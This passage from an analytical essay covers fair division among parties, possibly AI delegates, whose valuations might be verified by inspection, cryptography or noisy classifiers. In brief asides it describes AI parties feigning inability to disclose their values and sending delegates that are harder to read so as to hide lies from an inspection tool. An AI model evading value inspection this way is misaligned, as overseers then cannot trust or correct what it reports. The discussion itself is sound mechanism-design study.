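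Cole and colleagues prove that each party gets at least 1/e (about 36.8 per cent) of its Nash value, however many parties there are. With two equally weighted parties, the guarantee rises to half. The worst case is when everyone wants the same things. Two parties with identical tastes get 25 points each, and the mechanism discards half the cake. It discards nothing if the parties want entirely different things.

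The mechanism is a poor choice for A and B, because giving each of them half of both regions is also truthful and leaves each with 50 points instead of 33.3. Partial allocation does better in larger groups with varied tastes. If ten parties each want a different item, splitting every item equally gives each party 10 points, while partial allocation gives each 100.

The 1/e guarantee therefore shows what one mechanism can achieve, and a better one might guarantee more. But Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee n parties more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash values. This limit is three quarters for two parties and falls towards a half as the number of parties grows.

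The two-party case shows where the limit comes from. Each party has a favourite item worth about 50 points to it and almost nothing to the other, and both also want a pool of small items worth 50 points in all. In the Nash division, each gets its favourite and half the pool, for 75 points. Now suppose A claims to value every item equally. The Nash division for that report gives A everything except B's favourite, and those items are together worth nearly 100 points to A. A mechanism that guarantees a fraction r of Nash values must therefore give A at least a fraction r of those items, measured by the values A reported. Because the report doesn't distinguish between the items, we can suppose that A's true favourite is one of which A receives at least that fraction. A can then get about 100r points by lying, so a truthful mechanism must give A at least that much for an honest report. The same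 goes for B. They can't both get more than 75 points, so r can't exceed three quarters.

Perfect knowledge would remove this loss. It would help most in large groups, where any truthful mechanism must sometimes leave a party with only slightly more than half its Nash value.

### Checking values after the division

Knowing everyone's values in advance is a demanding requirement. In *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, Greco and Scarcello (2012) study a setting in which parties declare their values, receive indivisible goods, and have the values of those goods verified before any payments.

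Their inspiration was an Italian government assessment of research from 2004 to 2010. Researchers scored their own publications, and each institution then submitted up to three per researcher, choosing the set with the highest total score. It could assign each publication to only one of its authors. A national agency then scored the submissions to determine funding.

Greco and Scarcello describe two researchers with eight publications between them, two of which they wrote together. If each researcher gets credit for the publications assigned to them, one gets 25 points by being honest. That researcher can get 26 by marking down two solo papers from 7 points to 2, because the institution then assigns them the two joint papers. The agency never sees the marked-down papers, so it can't discover the lie. In a variant, the institution's total also drops, from 51 points to 49.

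Greco and Scarcello's payment rule removes the incentive to do this. After verification, it adjusts payments so that each party ends up with its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the group's total, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. In the example, each researcher gets 25.5 points. The rule calculates a party's payoff from that party's verified values and the others' declared values. So a party's own declaration can affect its payoff only by changing which goods the mechanism selects, and an honest declaration leads to the best selection.

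The resulting mechanism is truthful, efficient, envy-free and budget-balanced (the payments add up to zero). Without verification, no truthful mechanism can always be both efficient and budget-balanced. The mechanism also never punishes a wrong declaration. Greco and Scarcello point out that punishment could make any reasonable division rule truthful, but they consider it politically unacceptable here because a professor may honestly disagree with the agency's score.

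The verifier must learn what each allocated good is worth to every party, not just to the one that receives it. Calculating the exact payments also becomes impractical in large groups. Greco and Scarcello offer a version that samples some of the possible coalitions. This version stays truthful but balances the budget only approximately.

If A and B treated L and R as indivisible and could pay each other in points, A would get L, B would get R, and A would pay B 20 points. Each would end up with 60. Without money, A can compensate B only with slices of L, and A gives up 4 points for every 3 that B gains. They reach equality at 57.1 points each, the adjusted winner result. So even with perfect knowledge, the lack of money costs them 2.9 points each. (This assumes that a point is worth the same to both of them, which is a further thing to establish.)

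Money also lets the referee correct mistakes after handing out the goods. Without money, the referee must either check the valuations before dividing the cake or hold back part of the cake. When A claimed to value L at 61, adjusted winner gave it 82.6 per cent of L instead of 71.4. If the referee withheld the extra 11.2 per cent until it had checked A's valuation, it could give that slice to B and restore 57.1 points each. Unlike partial allocation, this only delays the use of the slice. The referee couldn't make this correction if A had already used up the slice, or if the good were a house.

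### What knowledge leaves unsettled

A gets 9.5 more points from maximum Nash welfare than from adjusted winner, and B gets 7.1 fewer. Once the valuations are public, each party can calculate which rule gives it the most and argue for that rule.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai favour the Nash rule, partly because no party loses when there is more to divide. Leximin lacks this property if it rescales values so that the whole cake is worth 100 points to everyone. Suppose a third party, C, values only a small plot that nobody else wants, while A and B divide L and R as before. Someone then discovers a new region worth 100 points to A on A's old scale, nothing to B, and, to C, a thousand times as much as the plot. A's old holdings are now a smaller fraction of everything A wants, so leximin takes part of L from B to compensate A. B's score falls from 57.1 to about 53.8, which gives B a reason to hide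 or destroy the new region. Under the Nash rule, B's score rises from 50 to about 58.3. This is a strong argument for the Nash rule when nobody yet knows how much there will be to divide, though it may not persuade B in the original two-party case.

Perfect knowledge of what the parties want also doesn't determine what they are entitled to. The Nash rule can give parties different weights by raising each one's value to a power before multiplying. If A counts double, it gets 80 points and B gets 40. If B counts double, A gets 44.4 and B gets 66.7. These differences are larger than the one between the Nash rule and adjusted winner. Cole and colleagues have the mechanism set the weights, because parties may not state their own truthfully. Even with equal weights, someone must decide who counts as a party. If B split into two parties with identical tastes, together they would get 66.7 points,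 the same as if B counted double.

Someone also has to enforce the result. After the Nash division, A would gain 13.3 points by seizing the sixth of L that B holds, and will be tempted to do so if it would lose less than that in the attempt. Nash's bargaining solution accounts for this kind of power because it maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If A could secure 60 points by force and B only 20, the solution would give A all of L and B all of R. A would have less reason to break that agreement, but B would get only 40 points, less than a proportional share.

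## Would parties agree to have their values read?

In practice, a referee wouldn't already know A's and B's values, so each would have to open a delegate to inspection, and either could refuse. Economists study such choices as problems of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but can't lie, because anything it reveals is in a form that nobody can fake.

### Unravelling

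Suppose that in the company that divides GPU servers among its teams, each team's need for fast servers is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, all equally likely. A team can prove its need by showing the manager its usage logs, and the manager gives each team servers in proportion to its expected need.

If every team kept quiet, the manager would assume the average need, 3. Teams with a need of 4 or 5 would therefore show their logs. The manager would then know that a silent team had a need of 1, 2 or 3 and would assume 2, so teams at 3 would show their logs as well. The manager would then assume 1.5, and teams at 2 would show theirs too. Only teams at 1 would have nothing to gain by showing their logs, and the manager could infer their need because no other teams would be silent.

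Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that it is so powerful because in any group that stays silent, some member would do better by disclosing. If the argument applied to values, nobody would have to force A or B to accept inspection.

People don't always reason this way. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory game in which one player saw a number and showed it to a second player or stayed silent. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more if the guess was high. Over 45 rounds with changing partners, many second players responded to silence with guesses far above the average of the numbers that were hidden, so players with middling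 numbers had less reason to show them. Guesses improved when players were told how often people with each number had disclosed it. A delegate programmed to assume the worst about undisclosed information would avoid this mistake.

Even when parties are perfectly sceptical, some information may stay hidden if disclosure is costly. Suppose a team loses 0.6 points by showing its logs. A team at 2 would net 1.4 by disclosing, which is less than the 1.5 that the manager assumes about silent teams, so teams at 1 and 2 both stay quiet. If the cost is 0.4, the team at 2 nets 1.6 by disclosing, and all the information is still revealed. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) confirms that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, contrary to a common claim. Parties are especially likely to disclose despite the cost when very bad cases are common, because silence then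 looks worse.

Doubt about whether a party can disclose has a similar effect. If half the teams, chosen at random, have no logs, the manager can't treat silence as an admission. The manager will end up assuming a need of about 2.6 for a silent team, and teams with needs of 1 and 2 that do have logs will hide them. Many AI parties could use this excuse. A neural network may be unable to show anyone its values, so one that is able but unwilling can claim to be unable too.

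Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the argument also needs finely graded responses. If the manager grants a server to any team whose expected need is at least 3, every team can stay silent and get one.

### What others can do with a known valuation

A more serious obstacle arises when someone who learns a party's values can use them against it. Ali and colleagues consider a seller who makes a buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the object costs the seller nothing. The seller does best to ask $50, so a buyer who values the object at $80 and discloses nothing gains $30. If that buyer proves the value is $80, the seller asks $80 and the buyer gains nothing. Partial disclosure can still help a buyer who values the object at $40, because proving only that the value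 is no more than $50 lowers the price to $25.

The chooser in cut-and-choose runs the same risk as the buyer. In the example from Bei and colleagues, the chooser wanted only the leftmost quarter of the cake, so the cutter cut off that quarter and kept the rest. That did the chooser no harm, but the cutter could instead cut off slightly more than the leftmost eighth. The chooser would take that piece, which contains just over half of what it wants, and the cutter would keep almost seven eighths of the cake.

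*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) describes the general strategy. A cutter who knows the chooser's valuation makes one piece worth exactly half the cake to the chooser and the other worth as much as possible to themselves. If A cut the cake in the running example, it would offer B all of R and a sixth of L. B would get 50 points and A would get 66.7. If A knew nothing about B, it could be sure of only 50.

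Refusing to disclose values may only delay their discovery if the parties divide similar resources repeatedly, like two teams that share a computing cluster every day. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024) describes a cutter who makes one cut per round to search for the point that splits the cake evenly for the chooser. If the chooser always takes the piece it prefers, each choice reveals which side of the cut that point is on. Ten rounds narrow the search to about a thousandth of the cake.

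Brânzei and Phillips find that the cutter learns more slowly when it makes two or more cuts, because there is more to learn. A chooser can slow it down further by sometimes taking the worse piece. If the pieces can be arbitrarily complicated, the cutter can hardly learn to exploit some choosers' tastes at all.

### Fixing the rule before anyone looks

The cutter profits because it decides where to cut after learning what the chooser wants. If both parties' verified valuations go into a rule they fixed beforehand, neither has a decision left to make, so the cutter can't use its knowledge to move the cut or misstate its own valuation. In the leftmost-quarter example, adjusted winner would give the chooser four fifths of that quarter and the cutter everything else, for 80 points each.

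Verification works only if it covers both parties' valuations. If an inspector reads only B's delegate and publishes the result, A can report almost the same valuation as B and take nearly all the gain from their different tastes. B would be right to refuse inspection unless A must be inspected too.

The parties also need to settle what happens if someone refuses. They can't assume the worst, as the GPU manager does, because valuations have no natural order from good to bad. Under adjusted winner, for example, A gains by seeming to want L less and B gains by seeming to want it more. A simple default is to split both L and R in half if either party refuses, which gives each party 50 points. Adjusted winner with true valuations gives A and B 57.1 points each, so both should accept inspection if they would give up less than 7.1 points to avoid it. Under maximum Nash welfare, B would get 50 points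 either way, so B would have a reason to refuse if it minded inspection at all.

One such risk is that others might use the information outside the division. Anyone who knows how much A wants L can threaten to damage it, or demand more from A in another negotiation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) relates this to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once the buyer has seen it, there is no need to pay. Each side would gain from sharing, yet neither can credibly promise to use what it learns only for their mutual benefit.

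### Disclosing only on agreed conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way to make such promises credible. A party would disclose its private information only to counterparts whose programs had committed to using it as agreed. The paper's main example is a territorial dispute.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of territory worth 100 points, and they fight if country 2 refuses. The winner takes everything, and war costs each side 10 points. Country 2 has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that the army is strong.

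A strong country 2 expects 60 points from war, so it rejects any lower offer, whereas a weak one would settle for 20. Country 1 does best by offering 20, which gives it 65 points on average, compared with 40 if it offers 60. So if country 2 is strong, they fight. Country 1 then expects 20 points and country 2 expects 60, and the war wastes the other 20.

Country 2 could admit inspectors to assess its army. If they learned nothing else, country 1 would find out how strong country 2 is, because a strong country would lose nothing by proving its strength and country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knows the right place, it will attack, and country 2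 will lose another 15 points, say. A strong country 2 that admitted inspectors would end up with 45 points, so it prefers war.

Now each country submits a device, a program that can read the other's device before it acts. Country 2's device reveals everything, but only if country 1's device has committed to offering 70 points to a strong country or 30 to a weak one, and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it now gets 70 points instead of 60, and country 1 gets 30 instead of 20.

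In the general model, a device contains two functions. One decides whether to disclose to each of the other parties, and the other chooses an action. Both depend on which devices the others have submitted. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. The theorem is that the parties can reach a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

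- Some joint plan, which may use a shared random signal, produces those payoffs.
- Each party, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others punished it.

The proof uses a device that discloses everything and carries out the plan if everyone else has submitted the agreed device. If one party has submitted something different, the device discloses to everyone except that party and joins in punishing it. That party must not learn the others' secrets, because it might then be able to escape the punishment or exploit them.

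Earlier results of this kind also required incentive compatibility, which means that no party would rather have the others carry out the plan as if its private information were different. The plan in the territorial dispute fails this test because a weak country 2 would lie to get the 70 points meant for a strong one. A folk theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for devices that can't verify anything, therefore excludes this plan.

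With verified disclosure, the weak country has no such option. It can prove the truth and get 30 points, or withhold it and face a war worth 20 points. The condition disappears because the outcome depends on what a party proves, and a party can't prove something false. Verification would also prevent the lost sales in Myerson's example, since the seller couldn't pass off $0 as $80.

An earlier and longer version, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), includes a case in which the private information is how much each of two firms values a prize. Both firms bid for the prize and pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm that values the prize at $80 bids $32 and expects to gain $32. With conditional disclosure, the firm with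 the higher value can win with a token bid while the other bids nothing. A firm that values the prize at $80 then expects to gain almost $64.

The longer version also shows that the conditions are unnecessary if country 2 can prove its strength without exposing its weak point, because ordinary unravelling would then be enough to avoid war. A delegate that stores its valuation in a separate file could offer this kind of partial disclosure, but a neural network that had to reveal all its weights might expose much more than its valuation.

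### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that every disclosure is true. Inspectors can assess an army, but a valuation is harder to observe, and DiGiovanni and Clifton don't explain how a party could prove its valuation. If A can pass off 61 and 39 as its valuation, it has as much incentive to lie as before. The theorem therefore describes what reliable verification would make possible, but the parties still need a way to verify values reliably.

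As with ordinary program equilibrium, many outcomes are stable, and some of them are unfair. In the territorial dispute, the devices can support any settlement that gives country 2, if it is strong, between 60 and 80 points. Each party's minimum depends on its power. If A could seize 60 points of the cake by force and B only 20, the devices could support a division that left B with 20. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties would have to coordinate on one outcome, and that AI systems whose developers hadn't cooperated might be unable to understand each other's commitments.

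Two devices that each wait for the other to disclose could also wait forever. The devices in the proof avoid this by checking whether the other parties have submitted the agreed devices. As a more flexible alternative, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulating programs, which sometimes cooperate without running a simulation. If the programs skip the simulation 5 per cent of the time, a cheat could exploit this to gain up to about 11 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. At 1 per cent, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

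*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that parties may find it impractical to reveal their models' source code. A reader might also find the private information in the code before any device had agreed to disclose it, which would defeat the purpose. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the AIs in a sealed box, much like the arena described earlier. If a copy tries to send out something that another party's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

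### Applying a rule to hidden valuations

A trusted intermediary could read both valuations, apply the rule and announce only the division. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) recount in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* how a similar scheme failed the poet Goethe. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the right to publish a poem and invited his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

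*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes replacing the lawyer with AI agents running in secure hardware. The agents assess an inventor's idea inside the hardware, and the buyer receives it only if there is a deal. But the agents need to recognise when it is safe to disclose information. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much ten language models disclosed with only a written claim that the setting was secure and with a successful hardware check as well. Seven models disclosed more with the check, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed more than twice as much. Three disclosed less, including GPT-4o.

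Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted intermediary. The first step is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In the scheme that Canetti and colleagues use for their simplest examples, the numbers g, h and a prime q are public. A writes its number in binary and picks a secret exponent r for each digit. If the digit is 0, A divides gʳ by q and publishes the remainder. If the digit is 1, A does the same with hʳ.

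Suppose q is 23, g is 2 and h is 3, and A publishes 9. The digit could be 0, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. It could equally be 1, because 3² is 9. So the published number doesn't reveal the digit. A could later claim either digit with such a small prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find both exponents when the prime is hundreds of digits long, so A can't switch. Committing to a value of 80 for L takes seven of these digits.

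A can then attach zero-knowledge proofs about the hidden numbers, such as a proof that its values for L and R add up to 100. Canetti and colleagues mainly use such proofs to hide the rule itself. For example, a seller can commit to a secret price, and a buyer who bids too little learns only that the price was higher. A smartwatch could handle the calculations in their simplest examples.

To hide their valuations while applying a public rule, the parties need another technique, secure multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate with fragments of the data. Suppose A splits 80 into 412, 903 and 765, whose sum ends in 080, and B splits 60 into 250, 118 and 692, whose sum ends in 060. Each of three machines receives one number from each party and adds them, giving 662, 1,021 and 1,457. These totals sum to 3,140, and the last three digits, 140, are the sum of the two valuations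 for L. No machine receives either valuation. To apply adjusted winner, the machines would also have to compute which party values L more, which takes more complicated steps. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that everyone used the committed numbers and followed the procedure. Canetti and colleagues cite a Danish auction of allowances for growing sugar beet as a real use of cryptography to protect bidders' valuations.

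However, the outcome can reveal a valuation. Adjusted winner gives the higher bidder 100/(a + b) of L, so when A learns that it will get 5/7 of L, it can work out that the two valuations for L add up to 140. A knows its own value is 80, so B's must be 60. No protocol can hide what A can infer from its own valuation and the result. With more parties or more regions, many different valuations may fit the same outcome, so each party learns less about the others.

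If all the proofs are valid, B can be confident that A fixed its valuation in advance, that the numbers had the right form, and that the division follows from the rule. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for A's computers, and a tiny chance of error remains. Canetti and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof conveys nothing beyond the exact statement it proves, and none of these statements is about what A really wants. If A lies and commits to 61 and 39, every proof will still succeed. Secrecy may even make the lie safer, because nobody can compare hidden numbers with A's behaviour elsewhere.

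To rule out this lie, A would have to prove the stronger claim that the committed numbers came from an agreed inspection tool's examination of A, or of a delegate known to share A's values. B could then rely on the inspection without seeing the result. But if the tool misread A's values, A could still give B a valid proof of the wrong numbers.

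## How accurate does a check have to be before honesty pays?

No real inspection tool will read every party's values correctly. Some tools may reliably catch certain lies and always miss others. Noisy tools may catch a lie one time and miss the same lie another time, and may sometimes flag an honest party as lying.

### Checks that exclude some lies

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, set out the standard model of partial verification, which rules out only some misreports. Each party has a type, which in fair division is its valuation, and its true type determines which types it can pass as. These always include the true type. They include every type if there is no verification, and only the true type if verification is perfect.

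The revelation principle can fail in this model. Suppose teams in the company with the GPU servers have a low, medium or high need for fast ones, and a team can pad its usage logs to exaggerate its need by one level but not by two. Every team wants fast servers, but the company wants only the medium and high teams to have them. If it gives them to every team whose logs show at least a medium need, the low teams will pad their logs and get them too. If it requires logs that show a high need, the medium teams will pad theirs to qualify, but the low teams can't pad theirs enough, so only the medium and high teams will get the servers.

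This works only because the medium teams lie. A truthful mechanism would have to give fast servers to any team that reports a medium need, and the low teams would then report a medium need too. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) describes Green and Laffont's own example, which has the same structure.

In the usual proof of the revelation principle, the mechanism carries out each team's strategy on its behalf. If a medium-need team's strategy is to pad its logs until they show a high need, the mechanism would do this for any team that reports a medium need. A low-need team could then report "medium" and get help with a lie it couldn't tell by itself. Green and Laffont's condition for the principle to hold rules this out by requiring that if a low team can pass as medium and a medium team can pass as high, then a low team can also pass as high. Singh and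 Wittman (2001) suggest that this condition may be too restrictive, so they study mechanisms that needn't be truthful.

Strausz restores the principle by letting the mechanism specify the evidence as well as the outcome. A medium team honestly says "medium", and the company then asks it for logs that show a high need. A low team that says "medium" gets the same request and can't meet it.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, do something similar for noisy tests. The referee chooses a test for each party after hearing its report. They also allow for parties that fail on purpose, as a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well. A test of how hard a party would work to get L might stop B from overstating its interest, but A could hide its interest by not trying.

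The revelation principle can also fail under adjusted winner. Suppose a check limits each party's lies to 5 points, and everyone knows A values L at least 15 points more than B does. A then does best to report 75 instead of 80, and B does best to report 65 instead of 60. But A's share of L depends only on the sum of the two reports, which is still 140, so each party gets the same 57.1 points as if both had reported honestly. No truthful mechanism could always produce the honest outcome here, because if B reported 60, A would gain by reporting 75.

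The lies cancel only if the check limits both parties equally. If A's delegate is harder to read and can hide a 10-point lie while B's can hide only a 5-point lie, the reports are 70 and 65. A then gets 59.3 points and B gets 55.6. This gives each party a reason to send a delegate that is slightly harder to read than the other's.

### Why excluding large lies isn't enough

Such a check gives surprisingly little help to a referee who wants honest reports, not just lies that happen to cancel out. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) report in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* that earlier work found partial verification "essentially useless" for designing truthful mechanisms. They conclude that a check must catch even negligible lies, at least of some kinds.

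*Mechanism Design: from Partial to Probabilistic Verification* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) considers checks that exclude every report more than a certain distance from the truth. If the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible valuations is also possible, then however short that distance is, these checks don't make any rule truthful that wasn't already truthful without them. Caragiannis and colleagues state this for rules that can use payments. *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (Carroll, 2011) gives a general treatment that also covers rules without payments.

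The reason is that a large lie can be broken into a chain of small ones. Suppose a check excludes lies of more than 5 points, and under some rule no party gains by a lie of 5 points. Could A, who values L at 80, gain by reporting 70 without the check?

Let D(t) be the advantage of reporting 75 over reporting 70 for a party that values L at t points, with B's report fixed. Each report gives the party a fixed share of the cake, and the value of that share is linear in t, so D is linear too.

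- A party at 75 must not gain by reporting 70, so D(75) is at least zero.
- A party at 70 must not gain by reporting 75, so D(70) is at most zero.
- A straight line that is at most zero at 70 and at least zero at 75 can't be negative at 80, so A likes the result of reporting 75 at least as much as the result of reporting 70.

A doesn't gain by reporting 75 instead of 80, so it can't gain by reporting 70 either, and the same holds for 65, 60 and so on. Carroll's supplement to the paper (2012) describes the general method, which is to add up the inequalities that rule out small lies to get the inequality that rules out the large lie.

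So if someone can gain from a large lie under some rule, someone can also gain from a small one, and a check that excludes only large lies can't make the rule truthful. Tao's theorem, that no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional, therefore holds even if the referee can catch every lie above some fixed size. The average of any two valuations covered by the theorem is also covered, so a large lie can always be split into small ones without leaving the theorem's scope.

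Caragiannis and colleagues prove a similar result for voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that in an election with at least three candidates, each of whom can win, if no voter can ever gain by misstating their ranking, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins. The theorem still holds if voters can lie only by swapping two candidates who are next to each other in their ranking. Any false ranking can be reached from the true one through a series of such swaps, without swapping the same pair twice. If a swap changes the winner from Ann to Bob, it must have moved Bob above Ann, or else someone could gain from a single swap. Because no pair is swapped twice, the voter's true ranking has Ann above Bob. Each change of winner therefore leaves the voter worse off by their true ranking, so the full lie cannot help them.

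The chain argument works only if every intermediate valuation is possible. If everyone knows that A values L at either 80 or 20, a check that excludes lies of more than 50 points excludes the only lie A could tell. Carroll finds that the result can fail when the set of possible valuations has such gaps. Kartik and Kleiner (2025), in *Convex Choice*, trace the result to a property of preferences: if two types would choose the same option from a menu, so would every type between them. Valuations that add up across slices have this property, but more complicated preferences may not.

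The result also concerns exact truthfulness, but a referee may accept a check that leaves some temptation to lie if it makes lying nearly harmless. If B is honest, A can gain up to 9.5 points when it can report anything, but only 2.1 if the check limits its lies to 5 points. B still gets 55.6 points, well above the 50 it could get from an equal split.

### One-sided and selective checks

The chain also breaks if the check rules out all lies in one direction, even small ones. Caragiannis and colleagues note that such one-sided checks have led to strong results in scheduling and auctions. For example, someone selling a computer's processing time might be able to understate its speed but not overstate it.

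*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) describes a government that auctions licences to trade in various cities. The government can check whether a winning company has enough stock to supply those cities, so companies can't overstate what a licence is worth to them. If each company wants only one particular set of cities, this check can replace payments in every rule that payments would make truthful. The check is no longer enough if a company wants two or more different sets.

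A check that catches only overstatement would not be enough to divide a cake; the referee would have to catch understatement as well. Suppose L is worth $800 to A and R is worth $200, or 80 and 20 points. If A reports 61 and 39, it overstates R by 19 points, and any misreport must overstate something because the points add up to 100. But a check on stock or cash measures absolute values. A could report $313 for L and $200 for R, which also comes to 61 and 39 points, without overstating the dollar value of either region.

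Ceppi and colleagues ask more generally which lies a referee can safely ignore. For a given true valuation and rule, they define the harmless set as all reports that would never leave the party better off than reporting honestly. With several parties, a report must be harmless whatever the other parties report. The referee needs to check only for reports outside this set.

Suppose a rule gives each team either a fast or a slow server, and suitable payments would make the rule truthful. A team that prefers the fast server can gain only by exaggerating how much better it is, so the company needn't check for understatement. Ceppi and colleagues find that the set of harmless misreports is large for deterministic rules like this one, but much smaller for rules that use lotteries and are truthful only on average. Dividing a cake is more like running a lottery, because 5/7 of L is worth as much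 to A as a 5/7 chance of getting all of it.

Under adjusted winner, A's harmless set contains only the truth. Reporting less than 80 for L helps A if B's report is slightly below A's false one, and reporting more than 80 helps A if B's report is higher still. A referee who doesn't know what B will report must therefore be able to catch every lie A might tell. Payments alone couldn't make this rule truthful, because a truthful rule with payments can't give a party less of L for wanting L more, and adjusted winner does that to whichever party wins L.

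Fotakis and colleagues instead have the referee check only a few parties, but check them exactly. Suppose three people live on a road at kilometres 0, 6 and 10, and a town wants to place a clinic to minimise the longest journey. The best site is at kilometre 5, halfway between the two outermost homes. The person at 0 could bring the clinic to their door by claiming to live at −10. To prevent this, the town can check the two outermost reported addresses. If one is false, it ignores that person's report and starts again with the others. It doesn't need to check anyone in the middle, because their reports don't affect the site.

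For decisions in general, Fotakis and colleagues propose a mechanism that selects each possible outcome with a probability proportional to a power of its total reported value. A higher power makes the best outcome more likely but requires more checks. With ten possible outcomes, about 23 checks are enough to get within 10 per cent of the highest total value, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. Honesty is then almost always in each member's interest. Without checks, a truthful mechanism can guarantee only a tenth of the highest total value.

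The mechanism penalizes liars only by ignoring their reports, and they still benefit from whatever the group chooses. This suits a clinic or a park, which everyone shares. In a division, the referee would still have to decide how much cake to give a party whose report it had ignored. With only two parties, checking only some of the reports would also save little, because both affect the result.

### Noisy checks with money

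Caragiannis and colleagues also model noisy checks. A party can report anything, but a lie has some chance of being detected. A party caught lying loses its payment and may also have to pay a fine. Caragiannis and colleagues expect lies further from the truth to be detected more often. If every lie has at least some minimum chance of detection, however low, large enough payments can make any rule truthful, including adjusted winner.

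They assume that the check never accuses an honest party. If it sometimes does, deterrence depends on how much more often it flags lies than honest reports. Suppose a tool flags 56 per cent of lies and 44 per cent of honest reports. Lying then raises A's chance of being fined by 12 percentage points, so a fine worth 75 points is enough to offset the 9 points A gains by reporting 61 instead of 80. An honest A would still pay an average of 33 points in fines, but the referee can offset this by giving each party a fixed 33 points. Because the payment is the same whatever a party reports, it doesn't change the incentive to be honest.

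Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, tested this idea with brain scans. A public good, such as a cleaner river, benefits everyone in a group, including those who don't pay for it. If people's taxes depend on how much they say they value the good, they have a reason to understate its value. Without outside information about values, no set of rules can ensure all of the following:

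- The group buys the good exactly when it is worth the cost.
- Honesty is always each member's best strategy.
- The members' taxes cover the cost.
- Everyone can expect to be at least as well off as if they hadn't taken part.

In each of 50 trials, the experimenters assigned each of ten subjects either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high value ($8 to $10) for an abstract public good. Subjects saw their value while lying in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They then reported "high" or "low". The good cost $5 per group member, and the group bought it if the reported values exceeded the total cost. A computer program called a classifier later guessed from each scan whether the value had been high or low. Subjects paid a higher tax if their report didn't match the guess.

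The experimenters told subjects that the classifier had been right 60 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment. In this one, it was right 56 per cent. Even so, subjects with high values reported them honestly in 99.5 per cent of trials, and those with low values did so in 96.5 per cent. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the benefit possible if everyone's values had been known. The best set of rules without scans would in theory have achieved 23 per cent.

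Such a poor classifier was enough in this experiment, but three features made the task easier than checking valuations in a division. One is that the experimenters set the penalties in money, so they could choose them separately from the benefits of the good. Honesty was the best strategy for both types of subject if the classifier was right more than 55 per cent of the time. But both types could expect to gain from taking part only if it was right more than about 60 per cent of the time, and the classifier fell short of that.

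The experimenters also knew each subject's true values because they had assigned them. To predict a subject's value in one trial, they trained the classifier on that subject's other 49 trials, labelled with the correct values. Nobody has scans labelled with A's true value for L. The classifier also had to distinguish only two possible values, which were at least $6 apart. As the chain argument shows, telling 80 from 20 is much easier than telling 80 from 79.

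The results also depended on what subjects believed about the classifier. They received no feedback during the experiment, and afterwards they guessed, on average, that it was 64 per cent accurate. The measured accuracy of 56 per cent had a standard error of 4 points, so the main experiment alone gives only weak evidence that the classifier did better than chance. Krajbich (2011), a doctoral thesis that describes the methods in more detail, reports that the instructions used worked calculations to explain why honesty maximised a subject's earnings. Subjects remained free to lie and to try to control their brain activity. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to the threat of a weak check when they believe in it and understand the incentives. An AI party that could test the tool on copies of itself might estimate its accuracy better.

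Krajbich also proves that, when money is available, any signal that carries some information about people's values can support rules with three of the properties above: efficiency, honesty as the best strategy and voluntary participation. The signal needn't come from the brain, so an AI interpretability tool would qualify if its readings were even slightly informative.

### Noisy checks without money

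When the parties can't use money, any penalty has to come out of the cake. Suppose the referee uses adjusted winner, and B is honest and passes the check. A knows that B values L at 60, and can report its own value for L as either 80, which is true, or 61. The check is right with probability r, so it flags A with probability 1 − r if A is honest and r if A lies. If A passes, it gets 57.1 points if it reported 80 and 66.1 if it reported 61.

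Suppose that a flagged party falls back to half of each region, worth 50 points. Honesty is at least as good as lying if

57.1r + 50(1 − r) ≥ 66.1(1 − r) + 50r

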